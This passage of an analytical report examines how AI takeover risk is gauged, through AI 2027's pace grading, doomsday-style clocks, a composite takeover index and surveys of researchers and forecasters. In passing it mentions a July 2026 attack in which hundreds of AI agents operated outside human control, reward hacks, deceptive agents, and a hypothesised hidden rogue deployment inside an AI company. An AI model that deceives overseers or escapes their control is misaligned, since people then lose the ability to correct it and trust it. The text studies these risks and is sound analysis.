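In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding work and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure compares speeds, so it doesn't show how much of the distance to superintelligence has been covered.

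Ten months of the scenario's calendar had passed by February 2026. At 65% of the scenario's pace, events had covered roughly six and a half of its 33 months, or about a fifth.

To get the 65%, the group gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. It then averaged the multipliers within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Without grouping by category, the multipliers had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less central.

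A pace can be converted directly into a date if it stays constant, unlike a position. The scenario's leap to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months, at the end of 2027, and end in mid-2029. AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 the group revised the pace to "more like 75%", which would bring the start forward to about August 2027 if the expected slowdown is left out. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) slightly shortened the group's forecasts in August, and in November AI Futures Project headed its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

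The percentage also depends on the scenario used for comparison. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. So 100% means roughly the pace that one forecaster then thought as likely as not. One graph published with the scenario also contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the group's actual model.

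The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. It said the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, where the group had graded the pace at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and that it had grown from there at about the rate they expected. They also pointed out that AI companies' revenue had exceeded the scenario's predictions. Their reply is reasonable, but it shows how much the grade depends on the size of the speed-up, which Lifland acknowledged nobody can observe directly.

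A reader of Second Thoughts raised a more basic problem. *AI 2027* predicts fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and correctly predicting the ordinary progress doesn't imply that the leap will follow. The AI Futures Project could answer that the leap depends on AI automating AI research, so faster progress in coding is at least relevant evidence. But the 65% comes entirely from predictions about 2025, and even a group that got that year exactly right could be wrong about whether automated research produces superintelligence within months.

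## Clocks, scales and indices

Some organisations publish their judgement of how close a catastrophe is as a single reading, such as a time on a clock or a score out of 100. A single reading is easy to report and to compare with the previous one, but it does not show the choices that went into it. For example, a board of experts sets the Doomsday Clock by discussion, while a formula produces the AI Overlord Index from public data.

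### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, has kept the Doomsday Clock since 1947, with midnight representing a global catastrophe. According to a press release from the Bulletin (2026), its Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026 the Science and Security Board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been.

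Accounts differ on what the seconds represent. University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes the clock as showing how much time humanity has left to avert a catastrophe, which makes midnight a deadline for action, much like Kokotajlo's point of no return. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) describes it as a rating of how close humanity is to ending, which is a distance from the disaster itself. The board's own statement, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), calls the new setting "the closest it has ever been to catastrophe", which is also a distance judgement, although it covers several catastrophes at once.

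The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) names AI as one of four dangers, along with nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The Bulletin's board put most of the blame on political leaders and on major powers that had become more aggressive and nationalistic. The statement's longer discussion of AI, under "disruptive technologies", begins with the use of language models in critical processes and their tendency to "hallucinate", or state false things as fact. These problems are real but have little to do with AI systems seizing power. The clock's reading does not show how much of its four-second move was due to AI, let alone to the risk of takeover. The board also set the clock almost six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

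Critics often say that the clock has no fixed unit. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose its first setting, seven minutes to midnight, because it looked good on the magazine's cover. A setting of 85 seconds is 80% of the way to midnight if measured from that first setting, 92% if measured from 17 minutes, the safest setting so far, and 99.8% if measured on a full 12-hour dial.

The moves have also become smaller. In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, the Bulletin moved the hands back seven minutes, 105 times as far as it moved them in January 2026. A second probably doesn't mean the same thing now as it did then, because the board has moved the hands so close to midnight that it has room only for small steps. It began giving the time in seconds in 2020.

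Other critics call the moves symbolic. The clock stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, and its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight. The Bulletin replies that the crisis was over before anyone could reset the clock, and that the clock is a metaphor for longer trends, not a forecast. It compares its work to a doctor's diagnosis, which combines many symptoms into one judgement.

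This is a fair defence of the slow moves, and a metaphor doesn't need a unit. But it means the public can infer from a move from 89 to 85 seconds only that the board thinks the situation has become somewhat worse. The board also wants to prompt action, which gives it a reason to avoid reassuring people, although it has moved the hands back several times. PBS calls the Bulletin a "science-oriented advocacy group", and its president used the January announcement to call for swift action from leaders.

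### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a Swiss business school, introduced the *AI Safety Clock* in September 2024, applying the Doomsday Clock's format to a single danger. Its midnight is the arrival of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, which IMD defines as autonomous AI systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. This is closer to AI takeover than the Doomsday Clock's midnight, but still a weaker condition, since a system could escape oversight and do a lot of damage without gaining control of anything that people could not take back.

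According to Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, a team of experts at the school's centre for digital and AI transformation chose the first setting after analysing a wide range of technologies. The clock has three inputs:

- Sophistication is how good AI is at reasoning and solving problems.
- Autonomy is how well it functions without human input.
- Execution is how far it can affect the world through infrastructure, social networks or weapons.

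The team has moved the clock towards midnight each time:

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Change | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | First setting | Analysis of AI technologies |
| By May 2025 | 24 | 5 minutes closer | Not given here, as this covers more than one move |
| 19 September 2025 | 20 | 4 minutes closer | Use of AI in weapons; the rise of AI agents |
| 16 March 2026 | 18 | 2 minutes closer | Better language models and agents; AI in critical infrastructure and military systems |

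IMD (2025) described the clock's four-minute move in September 2025 as the largest so far, so the five minutes it moved before May 2025 must have come in at least two moves.

Experts who accept the same evidence and the same three inputs could still set the clock differently, because they have to decide how much each input counts. Suppose AI becomes much better at reasoning but no better at operating machinery. One expert might move the clock by three minutes because reasoning helps with everything else, while another might leave it alone because a system that cannot act in the world cannot do much harm.

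The clock's pace is also hard to interpret. It moved nine minutes in its first year, and at that rate it would have reached midnight in about December 2027. It moved only two minutes in the next six months, which would delay midnight until about September 2030. Yet IMD (2026) attributed the two-minute move to notable advances in all three inputs and a tension between rapidly growing capabilities and human oversight. AI progress may have slowed by the team's standards, or the team may have made a smaller move to avoid reaching midnight too soon. IMD calls the clock a "symbolic measure" of how near the tipping point is, so it would be unfair to treat these dates as the school's forecasts.

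The July attack on Hugging Face would have been a good test of the clock because it fits much of IMD's definition, although few people would say the agents had general intelligence. IMD's page still showed 18 minutes on 5 September. The team may have thought the attack changed little, or it may not have reviewed the setting yet, since the clock's last two moves were six months apart.

### The AI Overlord Index

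Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) is a composite index that replaces this kind of discussion with a formula, combining 12 public measures into a monthly score for "how far AI has taken over". Zero is where each measure stood on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 100 is the point at which AI would effectively be in charge. The score for October 2026 was 40.5, and the projected end of human control was December 2031.

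The index is a useful example of how composites work, but it is poor evidence about takeover. Each of its five gauges has a headline finding:

| Gauge | Headline finding | Reading | Weight | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does on its own | Agents opened 1.9 million code changes on GitHub in October | 65.3 | 32% | 20.9 |
| What AI can do | None of the 10 new models tested in October beat the earlier best | 51.0 | 22% | 11.2 |
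| How much we lean on it | One in four US businesses uses AI | 24.8 | 20% | 5.0 |
| What AI broke | Courts have caught made-up material from AI 2,282 times | 16.5 | 14% | 2.3 |
| Money and compute | Big technology companies spent $202 billion on buildings and machines in a quarter | 54.3 | 12% | 6.5 |

All of these could rise a long way while people stayed firmly in control. A programmer who asks an agent for a code change can reject it, and a lawyer who submits an invented precedent has been careless but hasn't lost control. The readings also depend on what counts as 100. To score code changes, someone has to decide how many of them would mean that AI was in charge of programming, and no observation can settle that.

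*Releasing TakeOverBench.com* describes a site that tries to use more relevant measures. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the Existential Risk Observatory released it in January 2026. Where benchmark results exist, the site tracks nine dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper, including deception, cyber-attack, long-term planning and self-proliferation. A takeover would plausibly require several of these. But they are mostly what METR calls "means", and measuring them doesn't show whether agents have a motive or an opportunity to use them.

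#### What the weights and the brakes do

The unweighted average of the five gauges is 42.4. Bureau of AI gives the most weight to "what AI does on its own", the gauge with the highest reading, which raises the result to 45.9. Swapping that gauge's weight with the weight of "what AI broke" would lower the result to 37.1. Autonomy seems more relevant to losing control than damage such as invented court citations, but someone who cares about demonstrated harm could reasonably give damage the most weight.

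The publisher varied the weights by up to 10 points, and 80% of the resulting scores fell between 37.8 and 43.5. So for readers who accept the gauges, the score is fairly stable when the weights change. The test doesn't cover the choice of measures or where 100 is set, which probably matter more.

The published score of 40.5 is lower than the plain average, despite the weights, because of a separate deduction for AI rules in force. A "brakes gauge" for these rules stood at 39.2 in October and lowered the score by 5.4 points from 45.9. The monthly figures fit a formula in which each point on the gauge lowers the score by 0.3%, so a reading of 39.2 lowers it by about 11.8%.

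This deduction can hide changes in the rest of the score. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the score before the brakes deduction rose from 33.5 to 34.2, and the brakes gauge rose from 31.7 to 39.0. The published score therefore barely changed, falling from 30.3 to 30.2, even though AI had advanced and governments had responded.

Another problem with the formula is that, if no gauge can exceed 100, the score can't rise above about 88 while the brakes stay at their present level. It could reach 100 only if the brakes gauge fell to zero, yet the projected date is the month when the published score would reach 100. Without any brakes, the publisher projects a date of September 2030.

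#### Why the date moved later while the index rose

The score rose from 39.7 in September to 40.5 in October, but the projected date moved from November to December 2031. The projection assumes that the score will keep rising at the pace of the last 12 months, and that pace had slowed:

| Month of data | Score | Points left | Rise over 12 months | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 39.7 | 60.3 | 11.9 | 5.07 |
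| October 2026 | 40.5 | 59.5 | 11.5 | 5.17 |

There was less distance left to cover, but the pace had slowed enough to push back the date for the end of human control. The pace is measured over a 12-month window. It slowed because October 2025, when the score rose by 1.2 points, dropped out of the window and was replaced by a month with a rise of 0.8 points. The date therefore moved partly because of a rise that had happened a year earlier.

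Other windows give different dates. The pace of the last six months implies about May 2031, the pace of the last two years implies August 2030, and the pace since November 2022 implies July 2032. All of these use the same published scores, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the 12-month window to the others.

The method looks worse when applied to older readings. In October 2025 the score was 29.0, having risen 20.1 points in 12 months, so the same calculation would have put the end of human control in about May 2029. Over the following year the score rose 11.5 points, and the projected date moved more than two and a half years later. Some of the earlier rise may have come from changes to the index itself. In January 2025 the index began including data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models, and the score rose 3.5 points that month.

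Bureau of AI may also have a commercial reason to attract attention. Its website covers AI governance and the management of risks from AI models, and includes a directory of vendors. Readers have to fill in a form to see the sections that explain the weights and the method. It isn't clear how the site makes money, but a monthly estimate of when human control will end is likely to attract visitors who might buy from those vendors. The arithmetic is sound, though, and the publisher deserves some credit for printing enough figures for others to check it.

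### The technological Richter scale

The technological Richter scale rates how much a technology changes the world, not how soon the change will come. The statistician Nate Silver proposed it in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. The scale is named after the one for earthquakes, on which each increase of one means ten times as much shaking. Silver puts cars, electricity and the internet at 8. He puts fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press at 9, and the rise of the human species at 10.

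In autumn 2025, attendees at The Curve, a California conference for people who worry about AI and people who want to build it faster, put dozens of pins on a board to show where they thought AI belonged. Most pins were around 10, a few were higher, a handful were at 9, and only one was at 8.

That one turned out not to be a vote. The person who ran the board later said they had placed three starter pins, at 8, 9 and 10, to show people how to take part. They had expected some attendees to rate AI lower than 8, but nobody did. The pin at 8 and one of the pins at 9 didn't represent anyone's opinion, so the chart slightly overstated how much the attendees disagreed.

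The starter pins may have affected the real answers too. Someone who sees examples only at 8, 9 and 10 may conclude that 5 is not a serious answer. Attendees could also see other people's pins, and might not have wanted to place their own far from the rest. They had chosen to spend a weekend talking about AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

Each pin marked a person's middle expectation, so the board could not show whether someone at 10 also thought it quite possible that AI would end up at 8. It also did not show whether people expected the change to be good. Loss of control was among the most supported worries on a separate board about hopes and fears, but an AI that cured every disease and left people in charge could also belong at 10.

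A rating of 10 is compatible with any date. Many of the people with the shortest timelines had moved them later during 2025, and some who had expected drastic change in 2027 or 2028 now thought it was several more years away, but the pins still clustered around 10. Someone who believes that AI will matter as much as the rise of humanity can think we are nearly there or have hardly started.

The Curve met again in autumn 2026. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, the whole conference took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A board of anonymous pins would suit that rule, and asking the same question each year would show whether opinions had changed. The organisers would need a second board to ask how far along the path to takeover the world already is.

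## Formal surveys and how they compare with distance judgements

Formal surveys of AI researchers mostly ask for probabilities and dates. No survey published by November 2026 seems to have asked how far along the path to AI takeover the world already is. The usual risk question is how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest large survey, the median answer was 10%. Neither this figure nor Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" can be worked out from the other, so comparing them doesn't show that she is five times as worried as the typical AI researcher.

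### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, which asked the 2016 question about fractions, has surveyed researchers four times. It collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts found its 1,580 respondents by emailing 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the risk question was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

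The median has doubled from 5% in 2023, but opinion probably moved much less, since the mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2%. People like round numbers and few answer 7%, so the median can jump. Suppose 51 of 101 researchers say 5% or less and the other 50 say 10% or more, which makes the median 5%. If one researcher changes her answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles.

The low response rate is a more serious problem. When Grace (2024) summarised the previous survey in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. The response rate then was 15%. If researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply in 2024 as everyone else, their true share would be about 34%, not 51%, and the median would be below 10%. Even so, a third of the field would be giving an answer that most people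 would find alarming.

Some researchers chose not to take part in the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because of the perspective behind its questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to critics that everyone who completed the survey considered outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and that four versions of the question got similar answers. That is a good reply to people who blame the result on one odd question, but it doesn't address the missing views of researchers who declined to take part.

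According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. Including more of these researchers might have raised the figure, since several of the loudest warnings in autumn 2026 came from them.

A researcher can give a 10% chance of AI causing disaster in the distant future and still worry mostly about other problems, such as deepfakes. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said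 the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

### Forecasters and a monthly panel

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, debate the risks for months. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

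Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

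The superforecasters, who gave the lower estimate of extinction risk, were also less accurate than the experts about AI progress. This weakens the main argument for trusting them over the experts, which is their track record. It doesn't show that their 0.38% estimate is too low, because a person can underestimate AI systems and still be right that people will keep control of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026 the panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member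 of the public 2037. The superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts in 2022, but now expected faster progress.

One of LEAP's questions, about which of several AI progress scenarios the world will most resemble in 2030, comes fairly close to a distance judgement. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario when the time came, though many people would read that figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The experts were therefore forecasting a future judgement of how far the world had moved towards powerful AI, which could stay under human control.

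### Who gets asked

Several surveys have put nearly the same risk question to very different people:

| People asked | When they answered | Change from AI Impacts' wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| Attendees at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Counts any cause, not only AI, but only outcomes before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
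| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | By March 2026 | Adds "unimpeded" in brackets | Between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The summit was an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risk, and the figures come from the 59 who agreed to publication. Their median was two and a half times the researchers'. The question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, which should raise the answers, but it had a time limit, which should lower them. Selection probably matters more than either difference, since most people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely don't make a career of preventing one. One critic complained that the organisers had drawn attendees mainly from a single school of thought, circulated essays among them, polled them and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers accepted that the group was selected but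 doubted that the essays had changed many answers.

The Harvard audience gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap with AI researchers partly to self-selection, since people chose to come. It also mentions the added word, the more than two years between the surveys, and the answer format (the audience picked from ranges, while the researchers could write any number). All of these could have contributed, but with so many differences nobody can say how much each one did.

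Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. This idea is behind Cotra's claim that agents that care only about test scores could still have a reason to set up a rogue deployment. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such safety concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may go looking for the arguments.

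Researchers can choose specialists deliberately, but this narrows the group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. Its 272 participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive research contributions, and 214 completed all three rounds. They knew more about AI harms than a typical conference author, but many also had jobs that exist because of concern about AI's dangers.

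### The same 10%, for different outcomes

Distance judgements and probabilities obviously answer different questions. But even the probabilities don't all refer to the same thing, and several well-known ones happen to be close to 10%:

| Who gave the figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The median AI researcher in December 2024 | Extinction, or disempowerment that is similarly permanent and severe | No limit |
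| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Potentially within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic (more than 10%) | Extinction | The next decade |
| Experts in the Delphi study | More than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards |

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the figures for Hinton and the Delphi experts, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Hubinger's. Hubinger's claim is much stronger than the median researcher's because it covers fewer outcomes and has a deadline. The Delphi experts' outcome is much milder than the others, since a cyber-attack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

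The survey result also becomes more extreme as people repeat it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, summarised the researchers' median as something like a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all". He left out disempowerment, which may account for much of the 10%. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought the chance of permanent disempowerment was significant. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Cotra's fellow investigators, has guessed that an AI takeover would cause extinction only about a quarter of the time. If he is right, a 10% chance of takeover would include about a 2.5% chance of extinction.

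Dropping disempowerment from the question is the worst change for a comparison with Cotra, because that part covers takeovers with survivors. The full question should cover nearly every takeover, since losing control of the future for good is a severe and permanent loss of power. It also covers gradual disempowerment and people using AI to kill everyone, so a respondent's answer is roughly an upper limit on her probability of takeover. Someone who answers 10% might put the chance of takeover at 9% or at 1%.

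Other surveys cover control more directly. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who work in national security. In the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that they were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That could describe a takeover, but it could also describe the July attack, when hundreds of agents operated outside human control for several days without taking over anything that people could not take back.

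Large groups can also judge the present state of AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which draws on a large international group of experts, said that today's systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control, as Axios notes. The report came out months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its judgement describes AI's position in words but doesn't show how much distance remains, since a system that cannot yet cause a loss of control could be far from doing so or very near.

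In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, and 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human involvement. Someone who sees self-improvement as a step towards takeover could treat the second answer as a judgement that the step is complete. But about three in four respondents did not give that answer, so it is hard to say how far along the path the group as a whole thinks we are. Cybernews did not ask which steps would have to follow.

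### How quickly answers change

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have brought forward their forecasts of powerful AI without becoming noticeably more worried about it. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, in both 2016 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the 2022 survey, and by the autumn of 2023 researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 instead of 2059. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

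This is a reason to be careful about assuming that researchers who expect faster progress are also more alarmed. A researcher who thinks AI will arrive sooner may also think it will be easier to control than she had feared. Few respondents may work out one answer from the other, and 5% may simply be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The 10% median is nearly two years old. The researchers surveyed answered more than a year before the reward hacks that Cotra used as her starting point, and even longer before the attack, so it would be wrong to cite the median as a reaction to the events of 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that the conditions behind such estimates changed dramatically in one year, as AI became more autonomous and better at hacking and at speeding up AI research.

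The Cybernews poll ran from 1 to 9 October, after the attack. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at any time. There is no sign of a jump in alarm after the attack, but the lower share in October isn't good evidence that alarm fell either. The two questions differ in both outcome and period, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if Cybernews chose people at random.

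Researchers' views on the pace of AI development may have changed more. In December 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the future if AI development went more slowly over the next five years, and another 34% preferred a faster pace. In October 2026, nearly 40% of the Cybernews sample wanted companies to slow the most powerful models, and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Together that is about 55%, and the gap of about 20 points is too large for sample size to explain. But Cybernews may have reached a different kind of researcher, and it asked specifically about the most powerful models. Without an earlier Cybernews poll of the same people, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the events of the summer.

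A panel surveyed every month, such as LEAP, could detect a change much faster. On 8 May 2026, near the end of the panel's spring survey, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete. The panel had just forecast the longest task that a model could do 80% of the time by the end of the year. After such a result, the institute can ask the same question again and see who changes their forecast.

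Another method is to ask people in advance how they would react to hypothetical test results. METR (2025) and the institute did this in a pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. For example, participants estimated the probability that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

Individuals can respond within days. Cotra published her judgement two days after the joint report. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that by 10 September Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But a person who responds this quickly, having just spent six days reading about deceptive agents, may give that evidence more weight than she will a year later. Someone would have to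 ask Cotra the same question again to find out.

### How far experts disagree

Researchers' answers to the AI Impacts risk question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 2022 tournament, estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers. Experts also disagree about what AI will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey thought it at least 81% likely that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or less.

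A median can hide serious disagreement among experts. A median of 10% could come from a field where almost everyone says about 10%, or from one where a few people say 10% and the rest are split evenly between 1% and 40%.

AI models, by contrast, give similar estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates aren't independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text. That text includes people discussing this question, so the models may simply have learned which answers people consider respectable.

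There are too few distance judgements to measure their spread in the same way, but the reactions to the July attack suggest the spread is wide. Christiano thought the attack had followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, while many security specialists saw a failure of ordinary precautions. Nobody has asked both groups the same question about how far along the path we are, so some of the apparent disagreement may exist because they were answering different questions.

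### When 10% and "more than 50%" would conflict

A researcher can believe both that the July attack was more than halfway to a takeover and that AI has a 10% chance of leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment. These views are consistent if she thinks the remaining steps are hard or that people will prevent them, as in the ten-step example.

The two views conflict if she also believes that a world this far along will probably end in AI takeover. She would then have to put the probability of takeover above 50%, so she couldn't answer 10% to a survey question that covers it. Cotra never made that claim, and she called her path to takeover plausible rather than likely.

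Another possible conflict is over how the attack should change a probability someone already held. Suppose a researcher put the chance of a takeover at 10% in December 2024. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 would then be heading for a takeover. She thinks an attack like July's would have happened by now in 60% of those, but in only 20% of the other 900. That makes 60 worlds with an attack that are heading for a takeover and 180 that are not, so her probability should now be 60 out of 240, or 25%.

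If she thinks such an attack was equally likely in worlds that end in takeover and in safe worlds, she should stay at 10%, however alarming it looked. She can then call the attack more than half of the way to takeover without changing her probability. It would be inconsistent, though, to treat the attack as strong evidence that a takeover is coming and still answer 10%.

Most of the researchers behind the 10% median probably had no view in 2024 about how likely such an attack was. They haven't said publicly what they think now, so any disagreement with Cotra is still hypothetical. A disagreement would be easier to find by asking about an early step with a date, such as whether agents will be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company by the end of February 2027. Cotra thought they probably would be able to. If most AI researchers put the chance at 2%, they would clearly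 disagree with her, whatever both sides thought about extinction.

### A broad survey or a close investigation

Some journalists set insiders' remarks beside survey results, for different purposes. Portfolio uses the AI Impacts figures to show that the warnings from AI company employees in autumn 2026 reflect a worry researchers have reported for years. Alliancy sets the Cybernews poll beside the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It stresses that researchers fear misuse by people more, with 37.9% in the poll naming malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. NDTV quotes Coxon and Hinton, then offers the Delphi study's 10% as a less alarming estimate, but it is less alarming mainly because it refers to a much milder outcome. None of the three sets a distance judgement beside the surveys, since Coxon and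 Hinton were talking about deaths and deadlines.

A survey is the better evidence about what a profession believes, because it includes people with no interest in AI safety and no single respondent can change the median much. The combined answer may also be more accurate than most individual answers. If 100 people make independent errors of similar size, the error in their average will typically be about a tenth of one person's. But averaging doesn't remove errors that respondents share, so surveying more researchers won't help if most of them underestimate how fast AI is improving, as the tournament's experts did in 2022.

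Most survey respondents are not specialists in AI takeover. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and her colleagues warn that the participants' expertise is in AI, not forecasting. A researcher who makes image recognition more efficient may never have thought about how a company would detect a hidden group of agents. She can still give a sensible answer about AI in general, but to judge how far along the path to takeover we are, she would first have to imagine a path.

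Cotra had a path to takeover in mind and had just seen evidence that almost nobody outside OpenAI had seen. Her account of whether the agents cooperated, whom they tried to deceive and what surprised a specialist is more useful than any number of survey answers from people who had read only the headlines. Her advantage is smaller when she compares the attack with a full takeover, because nobody has experienced one. She had also taken the danger seriously for years before the investigation, much like the people who attended the summit on existential risk. Wijk and Greenblatt read the same transcripts but, as far as is publicly known, have not given percentages of their own. If they did, all three estimates would still come from people who work for safety organisations and had compared notes for six days.

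## Randomised tests of question wording

Changing how a question is asked can move AI researchers' forecasts by decades. In one case, a new answer format with examples cut the public's risk estimates by a factor of more than half a million. These results come from questions about dates and probabilities, so it takes some inference to apply them to judgements of how far along the path to AI takeover we are. But asking for those judgements involves similar choices about wording.

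### Why random assignment matters

Surveys that use different wording usually differ in other ways too. In 2012 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical human, and the median answer was 2040. In 2016 AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the answer was about 2062. The blog Slate Star Codex points out that the later definition is more demanding, which could explain the extra 22 years. But Müller and Bostrom also surveyed people from specialist conferences on artificial general intelligence, while AI Impacts sampled more mainstream researchers, so we can't tell from these two surveys how much of the gap comes from the wording.

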